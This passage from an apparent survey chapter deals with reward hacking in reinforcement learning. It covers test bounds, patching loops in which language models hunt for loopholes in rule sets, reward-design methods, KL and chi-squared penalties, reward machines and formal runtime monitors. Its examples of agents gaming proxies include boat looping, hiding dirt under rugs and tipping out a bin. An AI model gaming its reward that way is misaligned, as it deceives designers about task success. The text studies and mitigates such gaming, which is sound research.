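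A model trained to find loopholes becomes a hazard itself, because the skill evidently carries over to other environments. Versions trained only on the real rules matched more amendments in the invented and fictional environments than models trained on those environments did, by more than 15 percentage points in the best case. A team that uses such a model for auditing therefore has good reason not to deploy it for anything else.

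### What a clean test shows

Eventually a round of tests may find nothing. If a policy fails with probability p in each independent run, the chance of no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
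| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If a policy completes 3,000 test episodes without a failure, a failure rate above 0.1 per cent is implausible, because a policy with that rate would pass the test less than one time in 20. But a policy with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would still fail about 1,000 times in a million episodes of use.

The runs must also be independent. If the simulator and the policy are deterministic and the 3,000 runs use only 30 starting states, the designer has tested only 30 distinct episodes, and the bound is 9.5 per cent. If the detector catches only half of all failures, the bound after 3,000 independent runs doubles to 0.2 per cent.

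Repeated testing can produce a clean result by luck. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1 per cent, and each test is large enough to have only a 5 per cent chance of finding no failures. If a team keeps applying patches that do nothing and retesting with new starting states, the chance of at least one clean result in 20 tests is 64 per cent.

Even a perfectly conducted test applies only to the policy and conditions tested, and further training changes the policy. Suppose the policy uses an exploit in 0.1 per cent of episodes, a rate consistent with the clean test result. A training update based on 4,096 episodes would then include about four uses of the exploit, each with an unusually high reward. If every update doubled the odds of using it, ten updates would raise the rate from 0.1 to about 51 per cent of episodes. A clean test before training is therefore weak evidence about the trained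 policy, and designers need to test again whenever they resume training.

Adaptive stress testing can't supply this kind of bound, because it seeks out unusual conditions instead of sampling conditions as they normally occur. But it can find failures that random runs would almost certainly miss. If a failure occurs once in ten million runs, 3,000 random runs have only a 0.03 per cent chance of including it. Leike and colleagues note more generally that a test suite can reveal problems but can't prove that there are none.

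### Whether patching converges

Patching could eventually remove every exploit that matters, or each patch could just lead training to another exploit. Liu and colleagues extended the loop from 10 to 100 rounds in five of their environments based on real rules, and the results partly support both possibilities.

| Environment | Distinct loopholes found | Round with the best score | Pass rate in the last round (%) |
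|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 50 | 0 |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 0 | 17 |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 36 | 0 |
| Drug patents | 64 | 12 | 0 |
| Credit cards | 32 | 1 | 0 |

The scores suggest some convergence. The highest-scoring exploit appeared by round 50 in every environment, and within roughly the first dozen rounds in three of them. Later exploits earned less, as a designer would hope. By the last round, no plan passed in four of the five environments. The patches may have closed the loopholes, but dozens of accumulated patches could also have ruled out honest plans.

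The number of loopholes, however, kept growing through all 100 rounds. Some later plans used the same trick as earlier ones, reworded to comply with the patches. Liu and colleagues explain that many patches addressed the visible way of scoring rather than the mechanism behind it, and they conclude that the process does not stabilize. Multiplying every penalty by up to 20 delayed the first successful exploit but hardly changed the share of known loopholes that the model eventually found.

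In an environment with finitely many states and actions, patching must eventually end if every patch removes at least one deterministic policy that exploits a hole and no patch creates a new one. But a robot with four actions in each of 20 states has 4²⁰ deterministic policies, or about 1.1 trillion, so blocking them one at a time is impractical. Patches can also create holes. In Singh's audit, the penalty for uncertain predictions led one policy to end its imagined episodes immediately.

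Fixing the underlying cause can remove a whole family of exploits at once. Correcting a constant in PhysX did this for false contacts, whereas adding walls around the hide-and-seek arena only replaced one exploit with another. SocioHack's patches were written rules added to a prompt, so its results are stronger evidence about patches that forbid particular exploits than about repairs to a simulator's code.

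## Training methods that allow for an incomplete definition

Designers can patch only the holes that someone has found, but they can also change the training method so that undiscovered holes do less harm. To do this, they have to supply information that the written reward does not contain. Depending on the method, this may be the environments the reward was written for, the harms to rule out, the range of conditions the simulator should cover, or a policy that already behaves acceptably.

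### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers usually write a reward with particular environments in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants only in those environments. In their example, a robot must reach a target across dirt and grass. The designer never thinks of lava, so anything the reward implies about lava is unintended.

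The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of cells of each terrain that the robot crosses. Let w̃ be the written weights, M̃ the training environment, and φ̃ the average features of the behaviour that w̃ produces there. The probability that the true weights are w is then

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the belief about w before seeing the written reward, and β measures how reliably the designer picks good rewards. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written, using the behaviour each would produce. A candidate w therefore becomes more likely if the designer's reward produces better behaviour, judged by w, than the alternatives would have.

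In a small example with invented numbers, the robot can reach the target on the training map over six cells of dirt or four of grass. The designer could have written a reward that leads to either route, and wrote the one that leads over dirt. Each dirt cell is truly worth −1, but the robot doesn't know the values of grass and lava. It starts with four equally likely candidates for that pair of values and uses β = 0.5.

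| Value of grass | Value of lava | Dirt route | Grass route | Chance of writing this reward | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −50 | −6 | −12 | 0.95 | 39% |
| −3 | +48 | −6 | −12 | 0.95 | 39% |
| −1 | −50 | −6 | −4 | 0.27 | 11% |
| −1 | +48 | −6 | −4 | 0.27 | 11% |

The robot has learned that the designer probably dislikes grass, but it has learned nothing about lava. The training map contains no lava, so both possible values for lava predict the same behaviour there.

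Suppose a new map offers a short route over two cells of dirt and two of lava, or a long one over eight cells of dirt. The long route is worth −8 under every candidate reward function. The short one is worth −102 or +94, with equal probability, so it averages −4. A robot that maximises the average crosses the lava, just as it would if it treated lava as dirt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use a planner that compares routes by their lowest value under any candidate, so it takes the long route.

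Worst-case planning requires the candidate reward functions to share a reference point. Adding 110 to every return under the candidates that penalize lava doesn't change how they rank the routes, but it raises their values to 8 for the short route and 102 for the long one. The worst value across all candidates is then 8 for the short route and −8 for the long one, so the planner takes the short route through the lava. In a preliminary comparison, the best of three remedies was to make all candidates assign the same value to the average behaviour in training.

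In the main experiment, the training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and 5 per cent of each test map was lava. The robot avoided lava reliably when it had a separate indicator for each terrain. In a harder version, it had only 50 numbers per cell, whose distribution depended on the terrain. The robot still avoided lava when the designer fitted a reward to examples of dirt, grass and target using these numbers. It did much worse when the designer's reward used the output of a terrain classifier, because the classifier could label a lava cell as target before the robot began to reason about rewards.

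Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a cautious robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, and they expect that the posterior would be better used to ask the designer questions. The method must also solve a planning problem for each candidate reward, and it fails if none is close to the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows any set of candidates that permits Bayesian inference, but the set must still include a good one.

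The inference also assumes that the written reward works well in the environment the designer had in mind. If the designers of the CoastRunners task pictured a course without a lagoon, where scoring points and finishing the race went together, the inference would leave the agent uncertain which of the two mattered. If the agent instead assumes that they chose the score for the real course, it will treat circling in the lagoon as evidence of what they wanted.

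*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) presents a method in which the designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, and the rewards are combined into one posterior over the true reward. The method assumes that the designer's choices are independent given the true reward. But a designer who forgets a hazard such as lava in one environment will probably forget it in the others too, so writing more rewards does not necessarily correct the omission.

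### Keeping safety limits out of the reward

A designer who knows which harms to prevent can set limits on them instead of weights. A *constrained decision process* adds one or more cost functions to the environment definition, each with a budget. With a single cost, training has to

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where C(π) is the expected total cost of policy π and d is the budget. The usual method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and adjusts λ, the *multiplier*, as training proceeds:

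λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d)).

Here η is a small step size. The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds its budget and falls while the policy stays below it.

In the earlier example of the scratching robot, a fixed weight of 0.1 failed when pressing at 200 newtons produced 60 scratches and pressing at 10 newtons produced 20. Suppose the designer instead limits the average peak force to 20 newtons. With η = 0.001 and λ starting at 0, two updates with hard pressing raise λ to 0.36. Gentle pressing now scores higher, and the designer didn't have to find the weight by hand.

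But gentle pressing stays 10 newtons below the limit, so λ drifts down until hard pressing scores higher again. In the long run the robot presses hard about one time in 19, so the average force is exactly 20 newtons. This mixture is the best solution to the problem as written. To rule out hard pressing altogether, the designer should set the constraint's cost to 1 whenever the force exceeds 20 newtons, and its limit to 0. Rules about the order of events need a richer language, such as temporal logic.

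*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, October 2026) reports a small experiment with a cost function. A robot moves on a 5-by-5 grid with four cells of dirt and a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin one unit at a time or cover it with a rug. The proxy reward comes from a sensor that counts the cells that look clean, so covering dirt raises the reward as much as removing it. Osei added a cost of 1 for each rug and a cost of 1 for ending the episode while still carrying dirt.

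| Result in the final test episode | Trained on the sensor alone | Trained with the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading (maximum 24) | 23 | 23 |
| Rugs placed | 2 | 0 |
| Dirt delivered (maximum 4) | 0 | 2 |

The improvement is real, but the experiment was small, with one fixed layout and one final episode for each agent. Osei kept λ at 2 throughout, which made the cost an ordinary penalty, so the experiment did not test a budget or the multiplier update. Much of the improvement evidently came from demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of each training batch for the second agent. In an earlier version, newer data overwrote these demonstrations, and the agent fell back towards its old results even though the penalty was still there.

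Osei proves that in this world the rise in the sensor reading always equals the dirt delivered plus the total cost. Capping the cost at K would therefore guarantee that the robot delivers at least the sensor's gain minus K. The second agent had a gain of 3, two deliveries and a cost of 1. Since it placed no rugs, that cost means it finished with dirt on board, although Osei says the policy does not do this. Osei reports a gain of 2 for the first agent, but twenty cells look clean at the start and the final reading is 23, which is a gain of 3.

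The guarantee holds only because Osei knew both ways to cheat and gave each a cost. If the robot could also cover the sensor, the reading would rise without adding any cost, so the cap would not prevent it. Omitting a constraint therefore causes the same problem as omitting a cost term from the reward. *Correlated Proxies* makes the same objection, that constraints merely move the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints.

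### Training across many simulators

A policy can also fail because a setting in the simulator, such as friction, differs from its real value. In *domain randomisation*, the program draws new values for such settings at the start of each episode, from ranges that the designer chose. Training then maximises the average return over all these simulators. A *robust decision process* maximises the return in the worst simulator of a set:

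- Average training looks for max over π of E[J(π, M)], where M is a simulator drawn at random.
- Worst-case training looks for max over π of min over M in U of J(π, M), where U is the set of simulators.

Suppose the robot arm with eight parts trains on tables with low, medium and high friction, each equally often. The returns are invented.

| Policy | Low friction | Medium friction | High friction | Average | Worst |
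|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 8 | 8 | 5.7 | 1 |
| Careful | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.3 | 5 |
| Tips out the bin and refills it | 10 | 12 | 14 | 12 | 10 |

Of the two honest policies, average training selects the fast one and worst-case training selects the careful one. Average training would keep selecting the fast policy until slippery tables made up about 38 per cent of episodes, so it can produce a policy that nearly always fails under an uncommon condition. Worst-case training avoids this, but its result depends heavily on the most extreme conditions in the set. If the designer includes a table so slippery that no policy can move a part, every policy has a worst return of 0 and training cannot rank them.

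Both methods lead to tipping out the bin, because every simulator uses the same reward function. Physics errors also remain if all the simulators share them. For example, varying the friction and mass of a drinks can in PhysX 5.3.1 leaves the faulty contact threshold in every copy. Randomisation helps against exploits that need one particular setting or an exactly predictable response, as raising the temperature did in Ha and Schmidhuber's learned Doom simulator.

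Robust decision processes are easier to solve if the worst case can differ from one state and action to the next. The value of a state then satisfies

V(s) = max over a of min over P in U(s, a) of [r(s, a) + γ E V(s′)],

where U(s, a) is the set of possible transition rules for action a in state s, and the average E runs over the next state s′. As Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) explain in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, this assumption, called *rectangularity*, permits efficient algorithms but makes policies conservative. In the example, it would let the table be slippery whenever the arm lifts a part and rough whenever it slides one, which no real table is. Linking the errors across states removes such cases but makes the problem harder to solve.

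The designer also has to know the set before training. Dann and colleagues point out that no such set is available for a simulator learned from data, which is one reason they search for the simulator's exploitable errors instead.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Designers often have a policy that behaves acceptably, such as a model of human drivers or a language model trained on good answers. The proxy reward is usually reasonable for the behaviour of this *trusted policy*, because designers had seen or imagined that behaviour when they wrote the reward. Training can therefore subtract a penalty from the reward when the new policy moves away from the trusted one, much as a disagreement penalty keeps a policy near the data a learned simulator was trained on.

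Developers who train language models on human preferences commonly use the *KL divergence*, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new policy's probabilities and the trusted ones. For a single answer x, with proxy reward R̃(x) and penalty weight λ, the best policy is

π(x) ∝ π₀(x) exp(R̃(x)/λ),

where π₀ is the trusted policy. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out what this formula implies for two outputs that the trusted policy finds equally likely. The proxy alone decides between them. If λ = 0.5 and the worse output has a proxy reward 2 points higher, training makes it about 55 times as likely as the better one.

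*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that the penalty limits how far a policy moves from the trusted policy, but not in which direction. It therefore guarantees that hacking stays rare only if the trusted policy rarely hacks and the permitted change is small.

Small changes to a policy's actions can also add up over a long task. Suppose a trusted policy has a 0.1 per cent chance of entering a dangerous region at each step, and a new policy has a 2 per cent chance. Their action probabilities are close, but over 100 steps the chance of entering the region is about 10 per cent for the trusted policy and 87 per cent for the new one. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan found this pattern in insulin dosing, where slightly smaller doses led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. They therefore penalise changes in the occupancy measure, which reflects the states a policy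 reaches as well as its actions.

The definition of a good proxy also uses the trusted policy. A proxy is *r-correlated* if it has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward over the states and actions that the trusted policy visits. The proxy and the true reward may differ by any amount elsewhere. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the trusted policy.

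Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the change in true return:

[J(π) − J(π₀)]/σ ≥ (1/r) × {[J̃(π) − J̃(π₀)]/σ̃ − √((1 − r²)χ²)}.

J and J̃ are the true and proxy returns, scaled so that each is an average reward per visit. σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the trusted policy, and the *chi-squared divergence* χ² measures the change in occupancy. If r = 0.8, χ² = 2.25 and the proxy return rises by one standard deviation, the true return must rise by at least 0.125 standard deviations. At χ² = 4, the lower bound is −0.25 standard deviations, so the true return is no longer guaranteed to rise.

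The chi-squared divergence heavily penalises visits to situations that the trusted policy rarely encounters. If a new policy spends 10 per cent of its time in a situation where the trusted policy spends 1 per cent, this adds about 1 to χ². If the trusted policy spends only 0.01 per cent of its time there, it adds about 100. The same two cases add only 0.23 and 0.69 to the KL divergence. The theorem does not apply to policies that visit any situation the trusted policy never visits.

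Laidlaw and colleagues turn the limit into an algorithm by maximising J̃(π) − λ√χ², where the theory suggests the weight λ = σ̃√(1 − r²). They estimate χ² by training a second neural network to tell the two policies' visits apart. The table shows the median true return over five runs, using the best penalty weight for each method.

| Task | Trusted policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
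|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, policies trained on the proxy did worse than the trusted policy on every task. The occupancy penalty prevented this on all four, but the amount of improvement it sacrificed varied widely. In traffic and glucose control, it achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement that training on the true reward gave. In the pandemic task, whose proxy leaves out the political damage restrictions cause, it achieved only 11 per cent. In tomato watering, the penalised policy beat the one trained on the true reward, so training on the true reward had evidently not found the best solution.

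These conditions favour the method. Liu, Sun and Zheng point out that when the true reward is unknown, the penalty cannot be chosen by the true return it produces.

### New comparisons in 2026

Liu, Sun and Zheng compared this method with worst-case training over rewards. Their policy maximises its return under the worst reward that has correlation r with the proxy. Some algebra turns this into another penalised objective, with the proxy scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the trusted policy:

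r J̃(π) − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − J̃(π)²).

This is the exact worst case, so it is never looser than Laidlaw and colleagues' limit. However, both become positive at the same point, so they guarantee improvement on the trusted policy for the same set of policies. In the earlier example with χ² = 2.25, the guaranteed improvement rises only from 0.125 to 0.129. The new objective does penalise change more heavily when the proxy is weak. At r = 0.4, the penalty's weight relative to the proxy reward is 2.29, compared with 0.92 in the older method.

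In tests, the new method's policies had better worst-case returns than the older method's, and competitive true returns. The better worst-case returns are partly expected, since the new method maximises worst-case return. A more useful finding is that the original method had undertrained the network that estimates χ², so its policies still visited situations that the trusted policy never did. Training the network longer reduced these visits, even with the old objective, but increased the total training time from about 7 to 37 hours for glucose control and from 5 to 10 hours for traffic.

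A variant that restricts the worst case to weighted sums of known features did better when those features were correct. Its performance declined when the researchers scored it using features of the true reward that were missing in training. Liu, Sun and Zheng also report that there is no principled way to choose r, and the values they selected ranged from 0.3 to 0.9.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) made a less encouraging comparison in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. They asked whether any penalty weight λ would rate a good policy, trained on the true reward, above both the safe policy and one that hacks. Suppose the proxy returns are 10 for the safe policy, 14 for the good policy and 30 for the hacking policy, and that the good and hacking policies are at distances of 2 and 3 from the safe one. The good policy beats the safe one only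 if λ is below 2, and beats the hacking one only if λ is above 16, so no weight works. If the good policy were at a distance of 0.2, any weight between about 5.7 and 20 would work.

They checked this in ten training runs on each of four gridworlds, with two ways of turning the learned values into policies. The table shows how often a suitable weight existed for the χ² penalty.

| How the policy chooses actions | Box moving | Absent supervisor | Tomato watering | Rocks and diamonds |
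|---|---|---|---|---|
| More often the higher their value | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Best action, with 5% random choices | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |

This does not contradict the good result for tomato watering in *Correlated Proxies*. Opryshko and colleagues compared three finished policies and did not train with the penalty. Such training might have found a fourth policy better than the safe one. Laidlaw and colleagues also promise at most an improvement on the trusted policy, whereas the penalty passes this test only if it selects a policy trained on the true reward.

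*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the KL penalty limits how much a policy can learn. It instead penalises the size of the reward's gradient, which steers training towards solutions where small changes to the model barely affect the reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* responds that this penalty can vanish while the model still gives wrong answers. In a test reported in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), true reward under gradient regularisation fell to zero by the second pass through the data, as it did in ordinary training. The method proposed in that paper restricts updates to a few directions from a clean training run. Allowing fewer directions suppressed hacking more strongly but left the model less room to adapt.

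Opryshko and colleagues replace the trusted policy with trusted data. Their method first learns a reward model and a value estimate from examples without hacking. For each new experience, the method simulates further training with and without it, scores both resulting policies with the current estimates, and discards the experience if including it would lower the score. On four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, the method performed almost as well as training on the true reward. On the robot tasks, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual.

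Much of the benefit came from the clean data. Freezing the reward model learned from those data was enough to match training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. In tomato watering, the method also needed a world model that captured the tomatoes' true state despite the bucket. As Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge, the method would not have stopped the CoastRunners boat from circling to collect points, because a reward model that has learned to reward hitting targets would also reward circling to hit more of them.

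## Stating goals and assumptions in formal logic

A cost budget can limit how much force a robot uses, but is a clumsy way to require that the robot fetch a tool before it enters a ward, or stay out of a room while people are using it. Designers can write such conditions as a *formal specification*, a statement in a language with fixed rules of grammar and meaning. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025) surveys how roboticists have adapted this approach from safety-critical software to learned policies.

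Their example is a robot in an office building. It has to keep visiting two offices, stay out of the conference room when the room is busy, and visit the break room at least once. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) expresses this with ordinary connectives, such as "and" and "implies", and four operators for time:

- *Next* p means that p holds at the next step.
- *Eventually* p means that p holds now or at some later step.
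- *Always* p means that p holds now and at every later step.
- p *until* q means that q holds at some point, and p holds at every step before that.

The rule for the first office is "always eventually in office 1", which means the robot must visit that office again, however long it has been running. The rule for the conference room is "always (busy implies outside)".

A formula has a single meaning, so software can check it. For a small enough model of the system, a *model checker* checks every possible run and either confirms that all of them satisfy the formula or returns one that doesn't. *Falsification*, like adaptive stress testing, only searches for a violation, so failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

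Formal statements can also cover the learning code. Ghaffari (2024), in *Testing and Symbolic Analysis For Reinforcement Learning*, specified the update rules of standard learning algorithms and built tests from these specifications. To evaluate the tests, Ghaffari planted small faults in the programs. The tests caught 90 per cent of these faults for three-quarters of the agents. Generic tests that need no extra work from the programmer caught almost half of all the faults.

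### A score for how well a run meets a rule

*Signal temporal logic* (STL) extends LTL to measured quantities and to intervals of time. In STL, the rule "always stay at least 2 m from a person" becomes

always (d ≥ 2),

where d is the distance in metres. A designer can also limit the rule to an interval, such as the first 60 seconds.

STL gives each run a *robustness* score as well as a verdict of true or false. The margin at each moment is d − 2, and the score for "always" is the smallest margin in the run.

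| Distances (m) | Margins (m) | Robustness | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 2.4 | 3, 1, 0.4 | 0.4 | Satisfied |
| 5, 3, 1.5 | 3, 1, −0.5 | −0.5 | Violated |

The first run satisfies the rule with 0.4 m to spare, and the second breaks it by 0.5 m at its worst moment. "Eventually" takes the largest margin, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, and "not" reverses the margin's sign. The designer therefore gets a number from the formula without choosing any weights.

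Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, chose a robot's actions to maximise this robustness score. They trained a network to predict the robot's next state. At every step, the method searched for the series of actions with the highest predicted robustness, and the robot carried out the first action in that series. In simulation, the method balanced a pole on a cart for the full 200 steps and moved a robot arm to its target every time.

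### What can go wrong when the score becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards from each step, whereas "always" is scored by the smallest margin in the run. Summing the margins can therefore create a hole that the formula did not contain. Suppose a designer sets the robot's reward at each step to its margin, d − 2. A run with distances of 5, 5 and 1.5 m breaks the rule but totals 5.5, more than the 1.2 for a run that obeys the rule by staying at 2.4 m for all three steps.

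Giving the robustness score as a single reward at the end of the episode preserves the formula's meaning but provides little guidance for training during the episode. Kapoor and colleagues say that earlier methods with STL rewards tended to scale poorly and produce highly variable policies, especially on tasks with long horizons or several stages, so they plan with a learned model instead.

The minimum also depends only on the worst moment. Once the robot has come within 1.5 m of a person, moving away cannot raise its score. If it never comes that close, a larger margin always scores higher, so a robot that should work 2 m from people scores better by staying 20 m away, unless the designer caps the score.

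A combined rule may compare quantities with different units. In the pole-balancing task, the cart had to stay within 0.1 of the track's centre and the pole within 12° of upright. The score is the smaller of the two margins, so it can never exceed 0.1. With the cart at the centre, the pole can lean 6.3° before the score falls if the program measures angles in radians, but 11.9° if it uses degrees. The same runs satisfy the rule either way, but the two versions train different behaviour. Dividing each margin by its limit removes the dependence on units.

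### Reward machines

A *reward machine* is a small automaton that tracks progress through a task and gives rewards accordingly. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it by a finite set of states, a starting state, rules for moving between states, and a reward for each move. At every step, code called the *labelling function* detects which events have just happened, and the machine moves to its next state based on those events.

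In one example of a reward machine, a robot has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. Picking up the coffee moves the reward machine from its first state to its second. The robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the office if the reward machine is in its second state, and no reward if it is in its first. Stepping on a decoration ends the episode without a reward.

The same idea removes the loop from the toy version of CoastRunners. Suppose the 3 points per loop come from three targets, A, B and C, worth 1 point each. The machine needs eight states, one for each possible set of targets hit so far, plus a final state for a completed race.

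| Event | Machine's state before | Reward | Machine's state after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat hits A | A not yet recorded | 1 | A recorded |
| Boat hits A | A already recorded | 0 | Unchanged |
| Boat crosses the finishing line | Any set of targets | 100 | Race complete, episode ends |

B and C follow the same rules as A. The next table shows the returns for comparison at a discount factor of 0.999, with the finish line 50 steps away and each loop taking 6 steps.

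| Plan | Return under the original score | Return under the reward machine |
|---|---|---|
| Finish at once | 95.1 | 95.1 |
| Loop once, then finish | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Loop twice, then finish | 99.9 | 97.0 |
| Loop for ever | 498 | 3.0 |

The best plan is now to hit each target once and then finish. The targets still reappear in the game, but hitting them again earns nothing.

The policy must observe the machine's state as well as the boat's. Otherwise the same action in the same position earns 1 on the first loop and 0 on the second, and nothing in the policy's observations distinguishes the two loops. A reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Adding the machine's state to the boat's makes the race reward Markov.

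A reward machine has a finite memory, so it cannot count without limit. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the idea to pushdown automata, which add a stack of unlimited size. Even a task that needs only finite memory can require many states. If the boat has to hit 20 targets, the machine needs more than a million states when any order is allowed, but only 21 plus the final one when the order is fixed.

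The machine also depends on its labelling function. If the start and the finish share a line, a boat could reverse across it and complete the race at once, so the designer would have to add checkpoints. A machine that gives points only once for each part in a bin stops the robot arm from earning them twice, but the arm can still tip the bin out at the end and keep all its points. To prevent that, the designer also has to define losing a part as an event.

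### Proving a controller safe and monitoring the model

Any proof that a controller is safe relies on a model of the world, which may be wrong. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, combine the proof with a test of the model while the controller is running. Their example is a car that follows another at a controlled distance.

The model has two parts. One is a set of equations for how the gap between the cars changes, and the other is a rule for which actions the controller may take. The car may always widen the gap, at a relative acceleration of A. It may speed up towards the car ahead for one control cycle only if, at the end of that cycle,

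remaining gap ≥ (closing speed)²/2A,

which is the distance it needs to stop closing in. Suppose that A is 5 m/s², the car is closing at 5 m/s, and speeding up adds 2 m/s over a cycle of one second. The cycle uses up 6 m and leaves the car closing at 7 m/s, so it then needs a gap of 4.9 m. With 20 m to begin with, the action is allowed, because 14 m remain. With 10 m it is not, because only 4 m remain.

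Fulton and Platzer used a theorem prover to verify that the gap never falls below 0, whichever allowed actions the car takes and for however many cycles. The proof covers a set of actions rather than one fixed policy, so reinforcement learning can look for the best policy within that set. A second tool then derives two checks from the model, with a proof that they are correct:

- The *controller monitor* tests whether an action is allowed in the current state.
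- The *model monitor* tests whether the last action, under the model's equations, could have led to the state that the sensors now report.

For example, a car at 10 m/s that accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second should reach 11 m/s and travel 5.25 m. If it reaches only 10.4 m/s, perhaps because the wheels are slipping, the model monitor returns false. The equations now include the assumption that the tyres grip the road, and the monitor tests it in every cycle. Real sensors are noisy, so a usable model must also include an error tolerance.

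As long as the model is accurate, the car cannot collide, even during training. Fulton and Platzer tested this in simulation from 12,848 starting states, leaving out those where no policy could have avoided a crash. The table gives the results after 100,000 training steps.

| Outcome | Learning with monitors | Ordinary learning |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 0 | 10,492 |
| Loses the car ahead | 12,375 | 2,284 |
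| Follows steadily | 473 | 72 |

The monitors prevented every crash, but from 96 per cent of starting states the car fell too far behind the one ahead. Fulton and Platzer write that this happened less often with their method than with ordinary learning, but their own figures contradict this. The proof covered only collisions, which a car can avoid by dropping far back. Only the reward encouraged the car to follow the one ahead, and it rarely learned to do so with either method.

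When the model monitor returns false, the algorithm lets the policy choose any action, because if the model is wrong, the actions it classes as safe may not be. The guarantee then no longer holds. In a second experiment, the simulator moved the cars 2 units closer together with a probability of 5 per cent, which the model did not allow for. After 100,000 training steps, the monitored policy crashed from 5 starting states and the ordinary policy from 10,561.

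Fulton and Platzer also tried rewarding the policy for returning to situations that the model describes. In a test with the probability of a disturbance raised to 50 per cent, this reward reduced the number of crashing states from 41 to 34, which is weak evidence of a benefit. A designer could instead have the car switch to a fixed fallback, such as braking, but no fallback suits every mismatch. Hard braking, for example, is a poor response to ice. The monitor also detects a mismatch only after it has happened, which may be too late.

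This method restricts a policy's actions without analysing the policy itself. Manganaris and colleagues also cover methods that verify learned policies, which are usually neural networks. *Reachability analysis* works out which states a policy could lead to and checks that none is unsafe. A *certificate function* gives each state a number, chosen so that showing the number changes in a certain way proves the system safe. These methods also make assumptions about the environment, so a proof about the network can fail for the same reason as a proof about the car.

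### Goals that no Markov reward can express

Some formal goals cannot be translated into an ordinary reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent on a grid that may go in any of four directions as long as it always goes the same way. If the state is only the agent's position, no Markov reward makes exactly those four policies the best.

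Suppose a robot passes two doors and must lock exactly one, and its reward at each door can depend only on what it does there. Let L₁ and L₂ be the rewards for locking the first and second doors, and O₁ and O₂ the rewards for leaving them open.

| Policy | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Lock only the first | Yes | L₁ + O₂ |
| Lock only the second | Yes | O₁ + L₂ |
| Lock both | No | L₁ + L₂ |
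| Lock neither | No | O₁ + O₂ |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to L₁ + L₂ + O₁ + O₂, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable policies. The acceptable policies therefore can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the designer chooses.

This problem can be solved with memory: if the state also records whether the first door is locked, the reward at the second door can depend on that record. A reward machine can supply it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that follow-up work by Abel and others resolved a counterexample similarly, by constructing a richer state.

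Abel and colleagues give efficient algorithms that, for a known environment with finitely many states and actions, find a suitable reward or determine that none exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) adds necessary and sufficient conditions for a Markov reward to express a given ranking of policies. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which of these environments the agent will face may therefore be unable to write a correct reward, however carefully they state the goal.

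### Goals that training cannot guarantee

Discounting causes a different problem because it reduces the reward for later arrivals, while the goal "eventually reach the target" treats early and late arrivals alike. If one route always reaches the target after 300 steps and another reaches it after 10 steps but only 10 per cent of the time, the first route better satisfies the goal. With a reward of 1 on arrival and γ = 0.99, however, the first route has an expected discounted reward of 0.049 and the second 0.090. Raising γ to 0.999 corrects the order, but it would be wrong again if the reliable route took 3,000 steps.

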